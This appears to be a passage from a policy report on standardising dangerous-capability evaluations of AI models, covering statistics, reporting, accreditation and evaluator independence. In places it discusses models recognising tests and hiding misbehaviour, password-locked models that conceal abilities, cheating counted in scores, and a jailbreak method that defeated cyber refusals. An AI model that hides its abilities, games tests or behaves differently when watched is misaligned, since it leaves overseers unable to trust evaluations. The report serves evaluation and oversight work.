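Suppose a standard required stronger safeguards for any model that could complete this attack at least half the time. By raw score, only the newer version of Mythos Preview would meet that threshold, but both versions' intervals include 50%, so ten attempts are too few to tell whether either one does. They are also too few to establish that the newer version is better at this attack, although AISI had other evidence of improvement. The newer version completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it.

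A pass mark should therefore apply to the upper end of the interval, so that a model avoids the extra safeguards only if the whole interval is below the limit. This rule gives developers a reason to pay for more runs, whereas a pass mark on the raw score would let them do only a few and perhaps pass by luck. The rule is also expensive to meet. Even if a model failed every time, an evaluator would need 73 attempts to bring the upper end down to 5%, which could take 7.3 billion tokens at 100 million per attempt. Engineers in some safety-critical industries work to failure rates far below 5%, and no affordable number of runs could confirm rates that low.

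Evaluators can learn more from each run by recording partial progress. The earlier Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. A pass-or-fail score would lose most of that information.

The Wilson interval covers only the variation between runs of one simulation. Another network might be much harder or easier, and a hundred more runs on the first would not reveal it. NIST AI 800-3 proposes a statistical method for larger benchmarks and tries it on 22 models. NIST says the method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A committee could require an interval and a statement of which kinds of variation it includes, without prescribing one formula.

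A group of Princeton researchers argues for repeated runs on other grounds in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They tested 14 models across more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that accuracy had risen steadily since early 2024 while reliability had barely improved. Two models with the same average accuracy can behave very differently if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. The researchers mainly have in mind companies that want dependable agents. A model's unreliability offers little reassurance about misuse, because an attacker may need only one success.

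### What the report has to contain

The Network's members couldn't agree on how flexible a report template should be. One way around this is to require a short set of fields for every evaluation and leave the rest to the evaluator:

- the ability tested, the related threat profile and what the test leaves out
- the exact version of the model, the provider and the state of its safeguards
- the harness, prompts, settings and budget, with a summary of the elicitation that the evaluator tried and dropped
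- the scoring rule, with results for cheating counted both ways
- the number of runs, the number of successes and the interval
- any signs that the model recognised the test

The model's commercial name isn't precise enough for the second field, as the two results for Mythos Preview show. AISI points out that later versions of a model can produce different results without a new release.

The Network also wants evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs and the judge's decisions. An assessor can use these logs to recompute the score and look for cheating that the evaluator missed. The logs of a biological weapons test would be dangerous to publish, so a standard could allow a public report and a confidential one, as Canada's institute suggests. The public report should still contain every field on the list, with the sensitive parts described in general terms.

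All this takes time and money, and the Network acknowledges that it doesn't know which practices a poorly funded evaluator should drop first. If a test supports the release of a dangerous model, the evaluator probably shouldn't drop any of the fields above, since most of them only require it to write down what it did.

### Whether the science is ready

Critics of early standardisation can point to plenty of evidence that AI testing is too immature for it. Tests predict real-world behaviour poorly, and they can overstate or understate what a model can do. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they make attacks look easier than they would be in practice. Its token limits make the models look weaker than they are. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out. AISI says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended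 system.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. METR saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment. An evaluator can report such remarks, but the Network warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, and researchers have no settled way to measure this unspoken awareness. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A clean result can therefore be ambiguous even when the evaluator follows the procedure carefully.

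Benchmarks also quickly become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5 million token limit. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a time horizon. A pass mark based on those tasks would already be useless for telling the strongest models apart.

Other benchmarks contain mistakes. The Princeton researchers found wrong answers in the answer key of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, so an agent that was confident and correct could be marked as overconfident. When they removed the faulty tasks, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own success. An official pass mark on a flawed benchmark would give those errors legal or commercial consequences. A pass mark would also encourage developers to train for the test. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that NIST warns of this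 in a recent draft, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

These are good reasons not to set pass marks yet, but much weaker reasons not to set requirements for procedure and reporting. Evaluators don't need better science to name the harness beside a score, publish results under both treatments of cheating, or calculate an interval from ten runs. The comparison between 99.9% and 7.8% misled readers because the accounts they saw left out a fact that was already known. Reporting rules also help the science mature, since researchers can't work out why two laboratories got different results if neither recorded its settings.

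NIST has taken this approach in its own standards work. It is preparing a "zero draft" on AI testing, which it will offer to a standards body as a starting point and expects to change during the formal process. The outline in NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* puts specific test methods in an appendix, partly because some of them are immature. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), the draft that cites Goodhart's law, similarly offers a four-stage method for designing an assessment and sets no universal test.

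As with any process standard, an evaluator could follow every step and still run a poor test. A developer might then advertise that its model had passed an evaluation "to the international standard", and customers would take this to mean that the model was safe. The standard should forbid that claim and require the report to state that conformity applies only to how the test was conducted. The report should also explain plainly how the test conditions differ from real ones, so that the people deciding whether to release the model can leave a wider safety margin where the differences are large.

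A committee might add pass marks later, one test at a time. It would first need several laboratories to have run the test on the same model and got similar results, and researchers to have some evidence that the score predicted harm outside the laboratory. The Network's joint tests could help to establish whether laboratories get similar results. Like a compute threshold, a pass mark should go in a separate document, and it should have an expiry date.

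## Checking that evaluators are competent

An evaluator can record every setting of a test and still get the wrong answer through lack of skill. For example, a team will misjudge a model if nobody on it can tell a workable laboratory protocol from a plausible one with a mistake that would make it fail. A standard therefore needs a way to establish who is competent to run the tests. Much of what accreditors do in other fields would work for AI, but some of it fits badly.

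### What has to be checked, and who can check it

An evaluator of dual-use models needs expertise both in the field where a model could cause harm, such as virology or network intrusion, and in testing models. Few people have both. A virologist may accept a model's first refusal without realising that a reworded request would get an answer, while a machine-learning engineer may get the answer without noticing that it would not work in a laboratory.

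*Expected AI expertise for external assessors*, a set of guidelines from an existing certification scheme, applies its expertise requirements to the team as a whole, because there may be no single assessor who meets them all. A standard for evaluators should do the same. It should also cover what happens when a team loses its only virologist. The sensible rule would be for the team to tell the accreditor and stop issuing results on biology until it has a replacement.

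Competence also includes choosing a sound method and keeping records that let someone else recompute the score. The Network's guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) helps with this, but it concentrates on evaluators who use existing tests. Designing a new test takes more skill, because the evaluator has to show that the tasks measure the intended ability. An accreditor should treat running tests and designing them as separate competences, so that a group could qualify to run a published cyber test without qualifying to design one.

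At present, the client usually has to judge whether an evaluator is competent. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says that clients can't tell which firms can do the work, and that accreditation is the first infrastructure he would build. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs another evaluation company, says she has to help every client define what a good result would be. Fathom concludes that no two firms' results are comparable. Both interviewees sell evaluation services and could gain from accreditation, and their examples are business products such as insurance software. A large AI developer is probably a better judge of an evaluator's skill than an insurer is, but the public still has to rely on the developer's judgment, and the developer has an interest in the result.

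### Which existing standard fits which task

ISO and IEC publish a family of standards, numbered from 17000 upwards, for organisations that test, inspect and certify. Four of them could apply to work on dual-use models, and ISO/IEC 42006 supplements one of those four.

| Task | Standard | Example for a dual-use model | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | ISO/IEC 17025 | Running a cyber evaluation and reporting the score | Close, though methods are hard to validate |
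| Inspection | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examining a safety case or the isolation of a training cluster | Good for work that depends on expert judgement |
| Certifying management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1 with ISO/IEC 42006 | Deciding whether a developer meets ISO/IEC 42001 | Ready to use, but says little about a particular model |
| Certifying products | ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifying that one version of a model meets safety requirements | Premature without agreed requirements |

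Most evaluators of dangerous capabilities would need accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025. An accreditor assesses a laboratory separately for each test and lists the approved tests in a document called the scope. A laboratory whose scope covers only the factual accuracy of chatbots could not claim accreditation for testing whether a model can break into a network.

ISO/IEC 17020 relies more on professional judgement. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that resembles inspection. An assessor interviews the people responsible for a system, rates the work against a matrix of good practice, and writes a report with recommendations. The researchers tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing allocation tool at a public agency, and also interviewed six experts. The early evidence was favourable, but they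 ran both trials themselves. Before accrediting anyone to use such a method, an accreditor would want to know whether two separate teams would reach the same verdict on the same system.

Certifiers working under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 audit a company's procedures, so their accreditation is poor evidence that they can test for dangerous capabilities.

Companies are already selling several of these services. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that the British Standards Institution launched three schemes in October 2026. One tests finished applications such as chatbots for accuracy, relevance and toxicity. Another certifies how a product's risks are managed, and refers to a NIST framework and to ISO/IEC 23894, a guidance document with few firm requirements. Neither scheme appears to check whether a model can help someone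 build a weapon, though a customer could easily assume that it does.

Accreditation has gone furthest where legislators have already defined the task. In March 2026, according to Biometric Update, the testing company DEKRA announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it to assess three categories of biometric AI system. The EU's AI Act sets out requirements for those systems and a procedure for checking that they meet them. To accredit evaluators of dual-use models in the same way, an accreditor would first need an agreed test to include in the scope of accreditation.

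### What an accreditor would examine

Suppose a laboratory applies for accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 for one test, of whether a model can take over a simulated company network. The accreditor's assessor reads the laboratory's procedures, interviews the staff and watches them run the test. She then picks a six-month-old report of a model succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and asks for the evidence behind it. The laboratory should be able to produce all ten logs, the exact version of the harness used, and proof that the person who graded the attempts was authorized to do so. She could also ask a second employee to grade the ten attempts without seeing the first grades.

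| What the accreditor checks | Evidence from an AI evaluator | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff competence | Training records, a supervised test, blind regrading | Good |
| Technical records | Prompts, logs, code versions | Good |
| Measurement uncertainty | An interval, with the kinds of variation it covers | Partial |
| Control of the item under test | The exact version of the model | Poor if the developer can change it remotely |
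| Calibration and traceability | A frozen harness, checks on the servers | Poor, because no reference unit exists |
| Validity of the method | Trials, comparison with other tests, evidence about real harm | Poor for most dangerous capabilities |

Traceability means that a laboratory can link its measurements to an accepted reference. A laboratory that tests helmets can trace its scales through a series of calibrations to the kilogram. Hacking ability has no equivalent unit. A laboratory that tests AI models can show that its software works as intended and that it tested the model it named, but not that a score of 40% on its tasks means the same as 40% on another laboratory's.

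Validity is a more serious problem. The assessor can confirm that the laboratory followed its method, but not that the result predicts success against a real network. The accreditor could still accredit the laboratory if the scope described the test narrowly, as "attempts to complete this simulation" rather than "cyber risk". Readers of the laboratory's reports would then have to notice that the accreditation covers only the simulation.

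Accreditation is also too slow for AI. Under ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, an accreditation can last up to five years, with an assessment at least every two. Yet the EU code of practice's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognises that developers will often need at least state-of-the-art measures. A laboratory that was good at testing chatbots in 2025 could lack the skills to test the agents of late 2026. An accreditor for AI would need to reassess laboratories whenever models gain an important new way of acting, and could use short practical tests between visits.

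The accreditor also has to find assessors who understand AI evaluation. Most people with this expertise work for developers, evaluators or government institutes, so the accreditor would often have to borrow an expert from one laboratory to examine a rival. It may also need assessors with security clearance, because outsiders are least likely to be allowed to see the most sensitive questions in a weapons test.

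Measurement specialists could help with part of this. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the European Commission's AI Office has hired a consortium to develop evaluation tools and assess models' cyber risks on request. Its members include the consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone, and LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory. LNE's staff routinely establish how far a measurement can be trusted, which AI evaluators have mostly had to work out for themselves.

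### Carrying an accredited result across a border

If every country insisted on its own evaluators, developers would have to repeat the same tests many times, and countries without a capable laboratory would have no results of their own. Christoph argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026) that requirements should be clear enough for a regulator in one country to interpret results from a third-party evaluator in another.

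Accreditation bodies already have a system for ordinary laboratories. Until 2026, ILAC ran it for laboratories and inspection bodies, and IAF ran it for certifiers. A single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), then took over the work of both. Its members sign a mutual recognition arrangement, under which each accepts the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own.

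Imagine that a laboratory in Singapore tests a model's cyber capability and a regulator in Kenya wants to use the result. Assuming that both countries' accreditation bodies have signed the arrangement for testing, the result would travel like this:

1. Singapore's accreditation body assesses the laboratory and includes the cyber test in its scope.
2. Accreditors from other countries examine the Singapore body's own work from time to time.
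3. The laboratory tests the model and issues a report that shows its accreditation.
4. Kenya's accreditation body recognises the Singapore accreditation as equivalent to one it might have granted.
5. The Kenyan regulator decides whether to accept the report without a new test.

The system depends on the second step, called peer evaluation. European Accreditation's *EA MAC Newcomer Training session for EA Evaluators* (2026) describes a course in Paris that June for 21 potential peer evaluators, each from a different national accreditation body. European Accreditation says that signatories of the European agreement have to supply people for this work. One weakness is that an evaluator who is strict this year may face a strict visit in return, because the bodies judge one another. Another is that a peer evaluator might know accreditation procedure well but nothing about AI.

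A common mark for the arrangement will make such reports easier for recipients to recognise. Global ACI's *Newsletter* gives 1 May 2027 as the target launch date.

Kenya's accreditation body can vouch for the laboratory's competence, but the regulator still has to carry out the fifth step, deciding whether the test was relevant and whether the model's score is tolerable. Politics also matters. Christoph expects countries that import AI to be more willing to use a shared system, while those building their own industry may prefer domestic assurance, even at a higher cost, because it develops local expertise. American and Chinese accreditors have long recognised each other's ordinary laboratories through the same arrangements, but neither government would necessarily trust a laboratory in the other country to test whether a model can help with biological weapons.

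### The European scheme for external evaluators

The EU is closer than anyone else to having official criteria for evaluators of the most capable models. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, on the first draft of the code of practice, noted that the AI Act's preamble allows either internal or independent external testing. It also raised the question of who could test the most complex models.

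The final Code is stricter. Under Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter, developers who sign up must have independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. Signing is voluntary, and under the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial edition of the full text).

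The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises two situations in which a developer can do without external evaluators. One is when the model is "similarly safe" to another already shown to comply, a judgement based partly on comparable benchmark scores. This avoids repeatedly testing near-copies, but two models with the same scores may behave differently once a user gives them tools.

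The second exemption applies if the developer cannot find a suitably qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The think tank interface had proposed a similar rule in its *Position Statement*, with outside assessment required by default and an exemption only after a four-week search had failed. It also wanted the AI Office to run a clear accreditation scheme, so that developers would trust evaluators with sensitive information.

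Under this exemption, stricter criteria for evaluators make it easier for a developer to claim that none could be found. Suppose ten organisations want to test models for biological risks, but only two meet the stricter criteria. If both are busy when a developer is ready to release, the model may get no external evaluation, even though a less qualified evaluator might have spotted a serious problem. The AI Office could help by publishing a list of qualified evaluators and requiring developers to show that they approached all of them. It should also ask why any evaluator declined. An evaluator that declined because the developer offered only three days' access should not count as unavailable.

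In July 2026 the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) limited the discussion to evaluators that developers engage. It excluded the AI Act's scientific panel and the experts the Commission may appoint to carry out its own evaluations. Applicants to join the discussion had to show experience of high-quality evaluations, a record of influential work on AI governance, or both.

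The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, reports that 20 organisations were selected for a workshop and 19 took part. The proposed criteria cover domain expertise, skill in evaluating systemic risks, and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants generally received the proposal well but had questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and adding criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office replied during the workshop and in a written report, and says its answers are current views that may change as the field develops. Some participants presumably expect to be scored under the system, which makes them good at spotting impractical criteria but could also give them a reason to favour criteria that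 their competitors would fail.

If evaluators only need a minimum total score, one that fails completely on a single criterion can still pass. For example, a hypothetical scheme might award up to 10 points each for domain knowledge, evaluation skill and independence, and require 18 in total. An evaluator with scores of 9, 9 and 0 would pass even if the developer controlled it, and so would one with 0 for domain knowledge and 9 for each of the others. A minimum score on every criterion would exclude both. The AI Office should also score each type of risk separately, because an excellent cyber team may have no biologists. Who pays the evaluator may also affect its independence in ways that a score only partly captures.

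The AI Office is considering what to require of embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027 asks what qualifications they should have beyond the baseline, and whether public tiers of qualification would help. It also asks how to credit work that an evaluator did under a confidentiality agreement.

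That last question matters because some of the most experienced evaluators can't show anyone their best work. References from developers would be a poor solution because companies would be grading the people who examine them. A regulator could instead read the confidential reports or set evaluators a practical test. The call suggests a regulator such as the AI Office could do the grading. The AI Office will see many evaluations and can compare their quality, which an ordinary accreditation body cannot. But evaluators might hesitate to criticise the AI Office's methods if the office also graded them.

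Tiers could make it easier for new groups to enter the field. A university team might qualify to run a published benchmark, while only evaluators in the highest tier could work inside a developer's systems. But cautious developers might hire only from the top tier, leaving those in lower tiers without the work they need to improve.

### Proficiency testing

Proficiency testing measures evaluators' skill more directly than qualifications or past reports do. An organiser sends many laboratories the same item, such as a water sample with a known amount of lead, and compares their answers. ISO/IEC 17025 requires accredited laboratories to monitor their performance against others in this way where a suitable comparison exists. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers.

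The usual measure is the z-score:

z = (laboratory's result − agreed value) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation here is the spread that the organiser expects among competent laboratories' results. A z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a laboratory that scores 3 or more in either direction has to find out what went wrong.

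Suppose an organiser gives several laboratories the same open-weight model and the same set of cyber tasks. The agreed success rate is 40% and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points. If a laboratory reports 58%, the calculation is:

z = (58 − 40) ÷ 5 = 3.6

| Reported success rate | z-score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 0.6 | Satisfactory |
| 52% | 2.4 | Warning |
| 58% | 3.6 | Investigate |

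The laboratory that reported 58% might discover that it had counted cheating as success or given the model more tokens than the others did.

Chance can also produce a bad z-score if the test is too small. If the model has a 40% chance of solving each task and a laboratory tries 50 tasks once each, luck alone gives the laboratory's result a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50), or about 6.9 points, which is more than the 5 points in the formula. Roughly 15% of competent laboratories would then get at least a warning, and about 3% would have to investigate even though they had made no mistake. Reducing this standard deviation to 1.5 points would take nearly 1,100 attempts, which is practical for short questions but not for simulated attacks that use 100 million tokens each.

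The agreed value is harder to set. The organiser of a water test knows the right answer because it added the lead, but nobody can add a known amount of hacking ability to a model. When organisers lack a reference, they often use a middle value of the participants' results, such as the median. For AI, this could fail the best laboratory. Suppose seven laboratories report 37%, 38%, 39%, 40%, 41%, 43% and 58%. The median is 40%, so the laboratory that reported 58% fails. Yet it may have found better prompts and tools than the other six, in which case it alone measured what a determined attacker could get from the model. An 18-point gap is plausible, since the two harnesses that ARC Prize used on GPT-6 Astra produced scores 37 points apart.

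A developer can alter a closed model between one laboratory's test and the next. Tasks may also leak after a round, which makes them useless for later rounds. Open weights solve the first problem, because every laboratory can keep an identical copy of the model.

An organiser could avoid much of the difficulty by testing different skills separately. To check grading, it could have a panel of experts agree on the correct marks for a hundred transcripts, including several in which the model cheated, and then send the same transcripts to every participant. To check whether laboratories can run a test accurately, it could fix the harness, prompts, inference settings, scoring rule and budget. The z-score works for both exercises.

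Testing elicitation needs a different design. The organiser could take a model whose score it knows and train it to hide its ability unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers already build models like this to study hidden abilities. Laboratories would try to recover the ability without the password, and the organiser would compare each result with the known score instead of an average. A laboratory that recovered 90% of the ability would have done better than one that recovered 50%. The test would only approximate the real task, because a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to find than one a developer has overlooked.

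The closest equivalent to a proficiency test so far is the Network's series of joint tests. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, hallucinations and multilingual ability. Singapore led a second exercise on safeguards in ten languages, and a third in 2025 tested agents, including their cyber skills. The purpose was to improve methods, not to grade the institutes. In the language exercise, results could differ because of weaker safeguards in one language, an inaccurate translation or a stricter human marker. A true proficiency test would require several institutes to do an identical task separately and to accept that some might look bad.

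### The case against accrediting evaluators now

The main objection is that there are too few evaluators for anyone to be selective. In a 2024 report on AI accountability, NTIA found that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind AI development. It warned that demand for well-qualified and fully independent evaluators could exceed supply and raise costs. The software company Databricks told the agency that the field was not mature enough to support mandatory third-party audits, though it also builds AI and might have had to pay for them. Supply has probably grown since. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could name only six third-party evaluators of large-scale risks in 2023, while the AI Office found 20 organisations to invite in 2026. But the 20 may include governance experts who don't test models, and few of them are likely to cover any one danger.

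A second concern is that laboratories trying to pass will put their effort into paperwork. An assessor can check a training certificate in a minute but may need days to judge whether someone is good at finding a model's hidden abilities. A scheme that gave more weight to blind regrading and elicitation exercises than to documents would be harder to pass with paperwork, but more expensive to run.

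Accreditation could also shut out small groups. NTIA said that overly strict or concentrated credentials might artificially limit the number of evaluators, and suggested that openness about methods may be the most important check on quality, with or without credentials. A four-person university team might find a way around a model's safeguards that a large accredited laboratory missed. Accreditation should therefore determine only whose results count towards a requirement in the standard, and nobody should need it to test a public model or publish what they find.

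These objections are strong against a single demanding licence for all evaluators, but weaker against a scheme that starts narrow and expands. Developers already have to decide whom to let into their systems, and one group told NTIA that government involvement in credentialing auditors could lower the cost and security risk of giving them access. An accreditor could begin by assessing record-keeping, grading and the running of fixed tests, where it can tell good work from bad. New laboratories could have provisional status for a year, with reduced fees for small ones. The scheme should not cover elicitation or the design of new tests until exercises like the password test show that the accreditor can distinguish skill from luck.

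## Keeping evaluators independent of the developers they assess

A competent evaluator can still write a more favourable report than the evidence supports. The developer usually chooses the evaluator and decides how much of the model the evaluator can examine. It may also pay for the work and influence what the evaluator publishes. Even if nobody asks for a favourable result, an evaluator that hopes to be invited back can leave the most worrying test out of its plan.

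### How developers can influence evaluators

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new state laws on AI auditors, has warned that evaluators' contracts with developers can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about their models. Developers carried out 68% of these evaluations themselves. A small group of outside evaluators appears repeatedly in the rest, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

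Refusing fees removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free access and tokens from developers, which it also uses for its own research and engineering, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A developer could withdraw that support after a bad report. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and the Network's joint tests. It found that groups that designed an evaluation without controlling the computing, funding and model access behind it were at most partly independent. The finding is partly true by definition, because the paper's definition of independence includes being able to continue without a provider's approval, but it still illustrates how an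 evaluator can depend on a developer without receiving any money.

Control over publication is harder to judge. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than they should.

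Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a reasonable safety argument, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public and shouldn't have been the only judge of it. METR still criticised the company despite the redactions, saying that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration overall.

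Evaluators can also be biased toward alarming findings. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that such findings attract attention from the media, company founders and social media users, which puts pressure on evaluators to look for them. He suggests separating the companies that run tests from the groups that campaign for more testing. Independence from developers would not solve this problem, and publishing methods and transcripts would probably help more.

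### What AEF-1 requires

The most detailed attempt at a rule is *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates the first version to December 2025 and names Conrad Stosz and Karson Elmgren as its first two authors. AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time and includes a checklist for the evaluator to complete. Its main conditions are:

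- **Access:** the evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internal workings.
- **Resources:** it has enough computing to explore and repeat its tests, and enough time to be thorough.
- **Autonomy:** it decides the scope and methods and how to present the results.
- **Control:** the developer has no organisational or financial control over it.
- **Disclosure:** it reports potential conflicts of interest, including a competitor's shares in the evaluator and any evaluation staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor.
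- **Transparency:** it explains its methods.

The Forum names Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. Transluce used the standard for an evaluation of how chatbots handle mental health, and METR used it for a report on frontier risks. Staff of all three groups helped write the standard, so their adoption is weak evidence that anyone else finds it workable.

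*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard is full of loopholes. The checklist covers only staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a competitor, so it misses people who left last month or have a job offer. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment, and the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR appears to have volunteered information the checklist didn't require. He contrasts this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

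He also points out that the ban on control covers only the developer under assessment, so OpenAI could control a group that evaluates Anthropic. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. He acknowledges that nothing public shows Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

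A standard could easily close these gaps by asking about the past four years, job talks and close relatives, and by extending the ban on control to competitors. Disclosure alone should be enough for old jobs, since excluding everyone who once worked for a developer would leave very few experts. Anyone negotiating a job with the developer should leave the evaluation. The general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers most of these cases already, but an assessor will find it much easier to show that an evaluator answered a specific question falsely than that it breached a general duty.

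Every outside evaluator has a conflict of interest because they fear losing future access. A checklist can't remove this conflict, and readers learn nothing new from its disclosure because all outside evaluators share it. Removing it would require changing who decides on the next evaluation.

### The letter on embedded evaluators

On 18 September 2026, after several company heads had called for evaluators to work inside their companies, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter setting five conditions for such arrangements. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation organisations.

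1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies do not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
2. **Several viewpoints.** A developer embeds more than one organisation, covering different risks, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
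3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact material only for a limited time and to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** An evaluator that reaches an unflattering conclusion does not face a retaliatory lawsuit or the loss of its funding.
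5. **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The first condition allows a developer to pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, so an evaluator could still lose next year's contract after a harsh report. The fourth condition is meant to prevent this, but the letter doesn't specify what kind of funding would do so.

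The third condition might not have stopped Anthropic's redactions, because the company could have described the removed material as critical intellectual property. The letter names nobody to settle such a dispute. A standard could give the decision to a reviewer whom both sides accept and require the company to release the material when the time limit expires.

### The developers' case for a narrower role

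The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the fullest account of developers' reasons for wanting limits on outside evaluators. The Forum describes how outsiders can check a developer's own assessments, apply their own methods, or lend expertise the developer lacks. Those who lend expertise may simply be helping the developer's team, so a standard shouldn't count their work as an independent evaluation.

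The first concern is security, because an evaluator may receive confidential data or a version of the model with fewer safeguards, and every organisation that holds such material is another target for thieves. The Forum wants evaluators to show that they can protect sensitive information before they receive it, and to receive only what they need. It also wants to protect trade secrets such as training data and weights, and warns that a test may be impossible to replicate exactly if the method would reveal those secrets.

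Outside experts are scarce, so developers would rather use them on models close to a dangerous threshold than on every release. The Forum says that outside assessments complement a company's own safety processes rather than replace them, because the company's staff know the system best.

If an evaluator's approval became the release decision, a company could indeed blame the evaluator for a disaster. But addressing these concerns does not require letting the developer choose the evaluator or edit its report. A public body could select from evaluators with adequate security and assign the few available biologists to the models that most need their review. The Forum instead describes developers as deciding when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and it leaves funding and rules on sharing findings to later work.

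OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) calls independent evaluations critical and doesn't argue for narrowing their role. It is mostly about making their results valid. OpenAI advises evaluators on how to elicit its models' best performance and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent. It has also given the evaluators METR and Apollo Research access to its models' reasoning traces. These measures probably improve the tests, but they also give OpenAI some influence over how outsiders test its models.

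The playbook describes how the UK's AISI tested whether GPT-5.5 would refuse malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. AISI found a single method of attack that worked across these requests, so OpenAI got a bad result even though it had helped with the test. Evaluators should also add their own requests, because a test that uses only the developer's requests cannot find weaknesses outside them. The playbook does not address who should choose or pay the evaluator.

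### What happened when clients chose and paid

Supporters of reform often cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing more than twice its audit fee if it was strict. The letter's ban on other significant business is meant to prevent this kind of conflict.

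Credit-rating agencies are a closer comparison. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that turned home loans into a security chose and paid the agencies that rated it. If one agency seemed too strict, the bank could go to another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor forecasting and an unusually severe fall in house prices also contributed, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the conflict of interest alone. Still, the case suggests that adding more evaluators could make the problem worse if developers can still choose the most lenient one.

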